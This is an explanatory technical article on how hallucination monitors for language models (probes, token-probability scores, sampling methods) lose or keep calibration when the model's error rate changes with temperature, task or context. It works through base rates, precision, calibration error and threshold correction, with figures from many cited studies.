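# Keeping hallucination monitors calibrated when a language model's error rate changes

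## What a hallucination monitor measures and what it means for one to be calibrated

A hallucination monitor is a program that estimates how likely each output of a language model is to be wrong. A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, are as fluent as its true ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, define hallucinations as content that is "plausible-sounding but factually incorrect". Most experiments define a hallucination more narrowly, as an answer that a grader marks wrong against a reference answer. The monitor raises an alarm when its estimate exceeds a threshold, and an operator can then withhold the answer or send it to a person for checking.

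Developers choose the threshold in a setting where they know which answers are wrong. The monitor can become miscalibrated when they use it in a setting where the model makes errors more or less often.

### From an answer to an alarm

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, asked the open model Qwen3-14B which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The right answer is Glasgow. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it was not sure. It then answered York and rated its confidence at 85 out of 100.

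A linear probe gave a lower figure. While a model processes text, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them, known as the hidden state or the activations. A linear probe takes one such list $h$, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

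The probe gave the answer "York" a 0.665 probability of being correct, and so a 0.335 probability of being wrong. A monitor that flags answers whose probability of being wrong is above 0.3 would catch it, but with a threshold of 0.5 the answer would reach the user unflagged. York was wrong, but missing it at 0.5 does not by itself count against the probe, because if its probabilities are well calibrated, about one in three answers with that score will be wrong.

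### Training a probe and choosing its threshold

Training requires labelled answers. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, split questions from TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 17,944 for testing. They had a model answer the questions, labelled each answer by whether it contained the reference answer, and stored the label with the hidden state. Logistic regression then finds the $w$ and $b$ that make the observed labels most probable. In its ordinary form, it sets $b$ so that the average score over the training answers equals the share of them that were wrong. Every score the probe gives therefore depends on the error rate in the training setting.

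A probe should be tested on data held back from training, because a probe with more weights than examples can nearly always separate its training answers perfectly, whatever the labels. Its success on those answers is therefore no evidence that it works. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a probe dataset of 784 questions with 2,048 numbers per layer for each. Mrykhin and Malykh used their validation set to pick the layer, and the best one usually lay between the middle and the end of the network. More complex designs may improve little on a linear formula. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that plain logistic regression with a penalty on large weights matched or beat twelve more elaborate designs, though only in a controlled set-up with paired examples.

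The labels themselves contain errors. Obeso and colleagues had a language model with web search label the names, dates and citations in long texts, then tested this procedure on passages in which they had planted errors. It caught 729 of the 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict the labels, which are usually but not always correct.

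Developers also use held-out data to set the threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation data, counting false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Their probes detect requests for help with cyber-attacks, not hallucinations, but the work informed probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitors which inspect activations have become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

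### Monitors that do not read activations

The alternative that takes the least compute uses the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. A low average suggests doubt, but it may also reflect only an unusual choice of words, since "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer with different token probabilities. Even so, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found on 500 TriviaQA questions that this measure separated right from wrong answers better than a probe did in all five of their models with 410 million parameters or more (the largest had 7 billion). The probe's advantage was that it could produce a score before the model had written anything.

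Another approach is to ask the same question several times. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers Paris, Paris, Paris when it has learned the capital of France and Naples, Rome, Berlin when it has not. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. This takes five to ten times the computation. Kossen and colleagues found that their probes performed worse than the sampling methods, whereas Obeso and colleagues, working with long texts, found that probes clearly outperformed an adapted version of semantic entropy. These results don't establish a general ranking of the methods.

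A second language model can also act as judge, but Cherif (2026) points out in *HalluScan* that the judge can hallucinate too. In Cherif's tests on the outputs of four small models, the judge's scores were higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, when they should have been lower.

All of these monitors produce a score and compare it with a threshold, so a change in the error rate has the same arithmetic effect on each. But whether a correction works depends on what the monitor takes as input.

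### Before the answer or after it

The token position at which a probe reads activations matters a great deal. A pre-answer probe reads them at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates anything, while a post-answer probe reads them at the tokens of the generated answer. Kossen and colleagues compared the last token of the prompt with the last token of the finished response.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* argues for the earlier position, the last prompt token. Each token's state depends only on the text up to that point, so the state at the last prompt token is the first that can reflect the whole question, and the model produces the first word of its answer directly from that state. Later states mix the model's knowledge with the answer it has already begun, because each generated token becomes input.

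A pre-answer probe therefore gives one score per prompt. If a model answers the same question ten times with random sampling, the score is the same each time, even if six answers are right and four are wrong. A post-answer probe can score each answer separately, although in the multiple-choice tests of *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), probing after the answer improved the ranking very little in instruction-tuned models. The probe that scored York runs after the written reasoning and before the answer.

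### Counting alarms, ranking answers, stating probabilities

Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong. The share of answers that are wrong, here 0.5, is the base rate. The monitor raises an alarm on 400 of the wrong answers, a true-positive rate of 0.8, and on 100 of the correct ones, a false-positive rate of 0.2. Together, these rates are the monitor's operating point, and changing the alarm threshold changes both. Precision is the share of alarms raised on wrong answers, here 400 of 500, or 0.8. It depends on both the base rate and the operating point.

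In this example, the monitor flags exactly as many answers as are wrong, but only because 100 misses happen to cancel 100 false alarms. The share flagged generally differs from the base rate, so *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the difference between them as a separate measure.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Obeso and colleagues' probe reached 0.87 on long texts from Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy.

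A monitor can get a high AUROC by telling questions the model knows from those it does not, or by telling good answers to the same question from bad ones. Xi and colleagues measured these two abilities separately. Their probe ranked well over all questions, but its AUROC on Qwen3-14B was only 0.650 among several answers to the same question. The probe mostly detects whether the model knows the question, and is much weaker at judging individual answers to it.

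Calibration concerns the scores as probabilities. A calibrated monitor is one for which 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are in fact wrong. Take the 1,000 answers again and let two monitors sort them into the same two groups but attach different numbers:

| Group | Answers | Share wrong | Score, monitor A | Score, monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 500 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| No alarm | 500 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
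| AUROC | | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Calibration error | | | 0 | 0.295 |

Monitors A and B rank the answers identically. But a user who trusts monitor B's scores will think the unflagged answers are more likely wrong than right, when four in five are correct. A threshold of 0.5, which works for monitor A, makes monitor B raise an alarm on every answer.

The last row is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts outputs into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share that was wrong, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

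$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share wrong}_m - \text{average score}_m\,\bigr|$$

For monitor B that is half of 0.19 plus half of 0.40. Some papers, including *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compute it from the monitor's confidence in its own verdict instead, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

Monitor B has real counterparts. On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions about named things, Xi and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's stated confidence ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.812, but had an ECE of 0.529. The probe had an AUROC of 0.913 and an ECE of 0.014. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking either. If half the answers are wrong, a monitor that scores every answer 0.5 has zero calibration error but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Hallucination detectors can achieve low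 calibration error. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports values between 0.02 and 0.04 on four models, three of them medical.

The distinction between discrimination and calibration affects how to fix a bad monitor. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) says that a language model that discriminates well but expresses confidence poorly "needs recalibration, not retraining". Recalibration rescales a monitor's scores without changing their order, so it can turn monitor B into monitor A but cannot help a monitor that ranks at random.

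### Temperature and nucleus sampling

One common reason for a model's error rate to move is a change in how it picks its words. At each step the model computes a raw score $u_i$ for every possible next token. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) gives the standard formula that turns those scores into probabilities at temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

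*The Token Not Taken* (2026) uses an example with four tokens whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature $T=1$, their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. At $T=0.5$, the top token's probability rises to 0.87. At $T=2$, it falls to 0.45 and the last token's rises to 0.08. The formula does not allow $T=0$, and software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding, which always takes the top token.

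Before sampling, nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen $p$ and discards the rest. With $p=0.95$, the toy model loses its fourth token at $T=1$ but keeps all four at $T=2$.

### Three ways in which a setting can change

The source is the labelled setting in which the monitor was calibrated, and the target is the new, unlabelled setting. The base rate in the target can differ from that in the source for different reasons, which require different remedies.

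Under label shift, wrong answers become more or less common, but the distribution of monitor scores among wrong answers stays the same, as does the distribution among correct ones. The true-positive and false-positive rates therefore don't change. The probability of error at a given score does change, with the odds multiplied by the same factor for every output. The new base rate is the only unknown needed to correct the monitor's error probabilities.

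Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the chance of error for a given input does not. For example, users might start asking about more obscure people while the model stays as reliable on each question as before. Scores that were correct probabilities stay correct, and a correction designed for label shift would make them wrong. Xi and colleagues report what looks like such a case. They trained a probe on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-14B got 27% of answers wrong, and the probe's calibration error was no worse on EntityQuestions, where the model got 73% wrong. The probe did less well on two other question sets, and its probabilities did not transfer to mathematics problems at all.

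The remaining possibility is that the chance of error for a given input itself changes, and no common factor can undo the change. Temperature can do this. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's success rate on a question only relative to a decoding policy, and the toy tokens show why if each one is a complete answer. If the top token is right, the chance of error is zero under greedy decoding, 36% at $T=1$ and 55% at $T=2$. If the runner-up is right, the chance of error is 100% under greedy decoding, 80% at $T=1$ and about 75% at $T=2$. A pre-answer probe gives each question the same score at all three settings, even though the chance of error rises with temperature in the first case and falls in the second.

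An operator can't tell from the base rate alone which of these has happened, and the target data has no labels. The operator therefore needs to know how well they can estimate the new error rate from unlabelled outputs, when knowing that rate is enough to correct the monitor's threshold and probabilities, and when someone has to check some answers by hand.

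## How a change in the error rate alters precision, probabilities and the best threshold

The simplest case to work through is pure label shift when the operator already knows the new base rate. The rest is then arithmetic.

### Precision

Write $\pi$ for the base rate, and TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates. Out of $N$ outputs, the monitor flags $\pi N\,\text{TPR}$ wrong ones and $(1-\pi)N\,\text{FPR}$ correct ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and $N$ cancels:

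$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

This is Bayes' rule applied to an alarm. On 1,000 answers, the example monitor (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2) gives these results:

| Base rate | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision | Share wrong among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 600 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 400 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
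| 0.25 | 200 | 150 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 190 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

As errors become rarer, alarms become less reliable and unflagged answers more reliable. If a higher temperature raises the error rate from 0.50 to 0.75 (top row), precision improves. An operator who tracks only precision will think the monitor is doing better, even though 43% of unflagged answers are now wrong.

The formula is easier to use in odds, where the odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$:

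$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

In the example, TPR/FPR is 4, so an alarm multiplies the odds of error by 4 at any base rate. The odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1 at a base rate of 0.50, and from 1:19 to 4:19 at a base rate of 0.05.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula on real financial data. Their detector looked for economic announcements by flagging sudden moves in a stock-index future, and they used official calendars to check which flagged moments were real. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates, of which 100%, 82% and 10.5% had an announcement. Its precision was 1.00, 0.91 and 0.18, respectively. Averaging the first two figures would have given an estimate of 0.955 for the third set, whereas the formula gave 0.177 and the measured value was 0.183. They also point out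 that a test set with almost no negatives contains almost no information about the false-positive rate, which matters most when positives are rare.

Their result is better evidence for the formula than for the idea that a detector keeps the same true-positive and false-positive rates, because they entered each set's own true-positive rate. By their counts, that rate was 0.90 on the first set and about two-thirds on the other two. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) shows that reusing rates measured on one dataset can overstate precision on another. A classifier of design flaws in software automation scripts had a false-positive rate of 9.5% on its main benchmark. On a historical sample where 31.5% of cases were positive, the benchmark rates implied a precision of 77.9%, but the false-positive rate was 14.9% and precision was 71.7%.

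### When errors are rare

The effect of low base rates was familiar in medicine and computer security long before language models. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, and so do 9,999 healthy people. About 1% of the people who test positive are therefore sick.

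Axelsson then considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Axelsson had no experiments on security staff, but concluded from studies of industrial plants that most operators stop trusting an alarm system well before half its alarms are false.

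At low base rates, precision is roughly proportional to the base rate and inversely proportional to the false-positive rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% when one interaction in 100 is an attack, and 8.3% when one in 1,000 is. To recover the lost precision, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate tenfold.

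*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) applies the formula to programs that look for invented references in scientific papers, assuming that 2% of references are false. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 90.6% of the false references in the benchmark and wrongly flagged 15.4% of the real ones, so its precision at that base rate would be 10.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected only 47.6% but wrongly flagged 5.0%, for a precision of 16.3%. A program that only looked up each reference's digital identifier had the lowest false-positive rate, 4.3%, but it found so few false references that its precision would be 9.4%. The checker with the higher ratio of TPR to FPR has the higher precision at every base rate, because a change in the base rate multiplies the odds that a flagged reference is false by the same factor for every checker.

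### What counts as one output

The base rate of hallucination in a text depends on whether one counts tokens, claims or whole answers. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the hallucinated passages. Of 2,700 test answers, 943 (35%) contain at least one hallucination, but only 4.16% of the tokens are hallucinated. If a monitor had a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 at both levels, its precision would be 0.68 per answer but 0.15 per token.

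The operating point also depends on the unit, so a developer can't measure it per token and then use it with a base rate per answer. An answer in this collection has about 120 tokens, so a monitor that checks every token has about 120 chances to raise a false alarm on a fully correct answer. Itkin estimates that the false-positive rate per token must be near 0.01% to keep such alarms to 1% of correct answers. Even at a far looser limit of one false alarm per 100 correct tokens, the detector with the highest detection rate caught the hallucination in only 40% of the answers that had one.

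Published error rates are often measured in a different unit from the one a monitor needs. An audit of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, found invented references in 53 of them (1.1%). Kim and colleagues note that the rate per reference, which a reference checker needs, must be well below the rate per paper. The audit may have missed cases, but the 2% rate per reference that they assume still looks high. At a rate of 0.5%, the precision of Claude Opus 4.7 would be 2.9%.

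Developers can raise the base rate by choosing which items to check. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends running checks only at high-stakes decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks may be more common. Checking only the names, dates and citations in an answer could do the same for hallucinations, but developers would need to measure the operating point on those items.

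### Correcting a single probability

The same reasoning applies to a score. Let $f_1(s)$ and $f_0(s)$ describe how often the monitor gives the score $s$ to wrong and to correct outputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an output with this score is wrong are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}$$

Label shift leaves $f_1$ and $f_0$ as they were. Writing the equation once for the old base rate and once for the new one, and dividing, removes them both:

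$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\times r, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Elkan (2001) proved an equivalent formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The old probability already contains the ratio between $f_1$ and $f_0$, so nobody has to estimate either one, which would be very hard for activations with thousands of numbers.

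When the base rate falls from 0.50 to 0.25, its odds go from 1 to 1/3, so $r = 1/3$. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4, and multiplying by $r$ gives 4/3, a probability of 0.57. A score of 0.20 becomes 0.08. Monitor A gives only these two scores, so the corrected values match the precision and the share wrong among unflagged answers in the table. Without the correction, both scores are too high. They average 0.41 when only 0.25 of the answers are wrong, and the expected calibration error rises from 0 to 0.16.

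Correcting a linear probe only requires adding $\log r$, here about −1.10, to its constant term, because the probe's weighted total is the logarithm of the odds and the correction multiplies the odds by $r$. The weights, the ranking of answers and the AUROC stay the same.

Developers may need this correction even if the model's behaviour never changes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, describe a medical study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A classifier trained on them has a built-in base rate of 0.5, which is far too high for the general population. A hallucination probe trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers has the same fault. Their simulation used a neural network trained on two equally common classes. Correcting with the true base rate raised accuracy from 90.1% to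 94.0% when one class made up 10% of the cases, but by only 0.2 percentage points when it made up 40%.

The correction also requires the old scores to be correct probabilities. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) warn in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that the scores of modern neural networks often are not correct probabilities, and therefore calibrate them on held-out source data first. For the overconfident monitor B, when the base rate falls from 0.50 to 0.25, the correction lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.97, but the true share of wrong answers among answers with that score is 0.57.

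### The threshold with the lowest cost

Let $c_{\text{FA}}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a missed error, each measured as the extra cost compared with the right decision. For an output with probability $p$ of being wrong, an alarm has an expected extra cost of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FA}}$ and staying silent has one of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$. An alarm is therefore the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

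$$p \ge t = \frac{c_{\text{FA}}}{c_{\text{FA}}+c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, $t$ is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad, $t$ is 0.1, and the monitor should flag many answers that are probably correct. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points, an easy mistake here. Suppose every alarm sends the answer to a reviewer, at a cost of 1, and an error that reaches a user costs 5. The reviewer's time costs 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, so missing an error costs only 4 more than catching it. The threshold is therefore $1/(1+4)$, or 0.20. Using 5 instead of 4 would lower it to 0.17 and cause too many alarms.

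The base rate does not appear in the formula for $t$, so an operator who corrects the probabilities can keep the same threshold as long as the costs stay the same. If the operator keeps the old scores, the threshold has to move, which is done by dividing the odds of $t$ by $r$. With equal costs and a fall in the base rate from 0.50 to 0.25, the threshold's odds rise from 1 to 3, and the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Both methods flag the same answers. Using them together would correct for the change twice and, in this example, flag too few answers.

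Moving the threshold to 0.75 changes nothing for monitor A, because its flagged answers all score 0.80. At a base rate of 0.05, the threshold on the old scale becomes 0.95, so the monitor should raise no alarms. Using the alarms would mean 190 false alarms and 10 misses per 1,000 answers, whereas ignoring them means 50 misses. The alarms become worth using again once a miss is more than 4.75 times as bad as a false alarm.

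A monitor with lower precision can still be the better choice if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. Per 1,000 references of which 20 are false, Claude Opus 4.7 would catch about 9 more false references than Gemini 2.5 Pro but raise about 102 more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 is the better checker if missing a false reference is at least 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend checkers with few false alarms where reviewers are scarce, and checkers that catch more errors where a miss would be very harmful.

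### Which goals need a new threshold

Many operators choose a threshold to meet a goal other than minimizing cost. Comparing these goals requires a monitor with a full range of scores. The next table assumes one whose scores, in log-odds, are normally distributed around 1.42 for wrong answers and −1.42 for correct ones, with a standard deviation of 1.68 in both cases. This monitor is calibrated at a base rate of 0.50, and a threshold of 0.50 gives it the familiar TPR of 0.8 and FPR of 0.2.

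| Goal | Threshold at base rate 0.50 | At 0.25, on the old scores | At 0.25, on corrected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost, equal costs | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Precision of 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Highest F1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 500 alarms per 1,000 answers | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| False-positive rate of 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Holding precision at 0.80 lowers the true-positive rate from 0.80 to 0.47, because the monitor can keep only its highest-scoring alarms. Some monitors can't reach that precision at any threshold. Monitor A, which outputs only two scores, has a precision of at most 0.57 at this base rate.

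F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for calibrated probabilities the best threshold is half the highest F1 that the classifier can achieve. Since that maximum depends on the base rate, the best threshold changes with the base rate even if the probabilities have been recalibrated. F1 is also an odd goal for a monitor because whether an answer gets flagged depends on the other answers in the batch, and a monitor that can't tell right answers from wrong ones maximises F1 by flagging everything. In *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection*, thresholds tuned for F1 on the benchmark lowered F1 on outside data.

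Keeping the review workload fixed moves the threshold the other way. With fewer wrong answers, the old threshold produces 350 alarms instead of 500, so an operator whose reviewers have time for 500 can lower it. The operator doesn't need to estimate the base rate to do this, and can just send the 500 highest-scoring answers for review.

The threshold on the old scores can stay the same only when the goal is a fixed false-positive rate, because that rate depends solely on the scores of correct answers. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) proves the stronger result that the classifier that catches the most positives within a given false-positive limit is the same whatever the proportions of the two classes. If the operator corrects the probabilities, the threshold has to change with them, here to 0.25. Precision still drops from 0.80 to 0.57 when the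 false-positive rate is fixed.

Developers also have to estimate the false-positive rate from a finite sample. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) notes that a threshold that exactly meets a false-positive limit on a sample has a substantial chance of exceeding it on new data, and describes a method that adds a safety margin. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for language-model agents. Without a margin, an activation threshold set for 10% false alarms produced 11.4%. With a margin and a 5% limit, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 caught only 64% of the positive cases.

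## How far error rates move with temperature, task and model version

Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 usually moves a language model's error rate by a few percentage points. Changing the task, the input length or the model can move it by tens of points. Most of the evidence on temperature comes from open-weight models, which researchers can run at any setting.

### Temperatures between 0 and 1

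In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) had 35 open-weight models answer questions about sets of documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Each model ran eight times at each setting, and the study processed 172 billion tokens in total. Roig used templates to generate the documents from a database of invented facts, so a program could score every answer. Some questions asked for a fact from one document, and others required combining information from several. The rest asked about things the documents did not contain, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

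Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 (60%) of 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware, but the gains were small. With inputs of 32,000 tokens, the median accuracy gap between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, though a few models had gaps of 7 to 9 points. With inputs of 200,000 tokens, most gaps were below 2 points.

In Roig's comparison, temperature 0 had the lowest fabrication rate in 47% of the combinations. If temperature had no effect, that figure would be about 25%, so the count slightly favours temperature 0. Roig concludes instead that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, because one of the three settings above 0 had the lowest rate in the other 53%, but this compares one setting with the best of three. A clearer drawback of temperature 0 is that a model which always takes the top token can get stuck repeating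 itself until it reaches the output limit. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B ran to the limit on 14% of questions at temperature 0 and on 2% at temperature 1.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, found that temperature had even less effect in three-turn conversations where the model had to cite a source for its factual claims. Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate was 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1, and GLM-4.7's was 77.1% and 77.5%. Fan and colleagues could not change the temperature of the GPT models, and Google advises leaving Gemini 3 at its default of 1.

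These results agree with an early study, *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Renze and Guven, 2024), which tested nine models on multiple-choice problems and found no statistically significant change in accuracy between temperatures 0 and 1. But on the engineering tasks in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), temperature barely affected two Gemma 4 models over this range, while the other models tested did worse as it rose unless they reasoned before answering. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 résumés and detected fewer errors at the higher temperature, with 2.48 per résumé at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1, although the counts varied so much between résumés that the difference may be noise.

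### Temperatures above 1

Small models can fail badly at higher temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. At temperature 1.0, twelve of the thirteen models had kept their accuracy. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro and the other seven lost at most 10. Two of those seven went on to lose more than half of their accuracy at some temperature up to 2.0. La Rosa used only 50 questions from each test, so the individual figures are rough.

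Most of this loss comes from outputs that ran to the length limit or never gave an answer, rather than from hallucination in the usual sense. In the six fragile models, the share of such outputs rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of finished wrong answers stayed flat or fell. La Rosa had a language model label a sample of the outputs, and it classed every Llama-3.1 output in the sample that hit the limit at temperature 1.3 as degenerate text.

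An operator can catch these outputs by checking their length, without a probe or labels. A grader that doesn't exclude them will count them as wrong answers and inflate the base rate. On GSM8K, the grading program takes the last number in a garbled text as the model's answer. In one run of Llama-3.2-3B, the measured error rate on GSM8K rose from 26% at temperature 0.7 to 57% at 1.3, where 53% of outputs hit the length limit. Discarding improbable tokens before sampling, as top-p does, prevents much of the loss in accuracy. La Rosa tried several such methods on four fragile models, and the best one brought accuracy back to within six percentage points of its level at 0.7.

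High temperatures also reduce accuracy on short factual answers, which leave less room for runaway text. In *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) collected 1,000 questions per dataset that a model had answered correctly at temperature 0, then asked each one ten times at every temperature tested, up to 2.0. Some small models lost over 60% of their accuracy. The experiment could not have shown an improvement, because it left out every question that the model had got wrong at temperature 0. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* included such questions, and the accuracy of a Llama-3-8B model without instruction tuning still fell from 59.2% at temperature 0.1 to 33.6% at 2.0.

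### Why many errors survive resampling

Temperature does not change how tokens rank by probability, so a wrong token that ranks first at temperature 0 still ranks first at temperature 1, and a new sample will often repeat the mistake. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 1,000 wrong answers that the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B had given under greedy decoding, each with an average token probability of at least 0.95, and sampled ten new answers to each question.

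| Temperature | Mistral-7B, same wrong answer | Mistral-7B, right answer | Qwen3-8B, same wrong answer | Qwen3-8B, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

At temperature 1, both models repeated the same mistake less than half the time, but they mostly replaced it with another wrong answer. These errors are hard to detect by comparing several answers to the same question. For Mistral-7B at temperature 0.7, agreement between samples had an AUROC of only 0.535, close to guessing. The experiment covers only very confident errors, and less confident ones probably change more from sample to sample.

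Other errors come only from sampling. The model's most probable answer is right, but now and then it draws an unlikely token and continues from there. This happens more often at higher temperatures.

A higher temperature therefore makes errors more likely on some questions and less likely on others, as in the earlier example with four tokens. Suppose a model is wrong on half its questions at temperature 0. If at temperature 1 it gets 12% of the questions it had missed right and 12% of the others wrong, its error rate is still 50%. Offsetting changes like these could explain why the error rates in *HalluHard* barely moved. Even when the error rate is stable, the model may be making different errors.

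### Task and context length

A model's error rate depends far more on the subject of the questions than on the temperature. Fan and colleagues built *HalluHard* from 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. For every subject except programming, a language model looked up each cited source and checked that it existed and supported the claim. By this strict standard, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 44.8% of its legal claims, 84.0% of its claims about research and 85.6% of its medical claims. Its rate for programming was 25.7%, but that is the share of responses containing at least one invented package, function or installation command, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Within programming, GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its responses about Python and 63.3% of those about Scala, a less common language.

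Giving the model a search tool can change the base rate as much as a new subject does. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's average rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2%. Its medical rate fell to 29.2%, while its programming rate rose slightly, to 29.0%. Later in a conversation, models hallucinated more in the three subjects with citations, partly because they repeated their earlier mistakes. They hallucinated less in programming, which Fan and colleagues attribute to narrower follow-up questions.

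In Roig's data, with the documents held constant, Qwen3 14B was wrong on 17% of the questions that needed one document and 56% of those that needed several.

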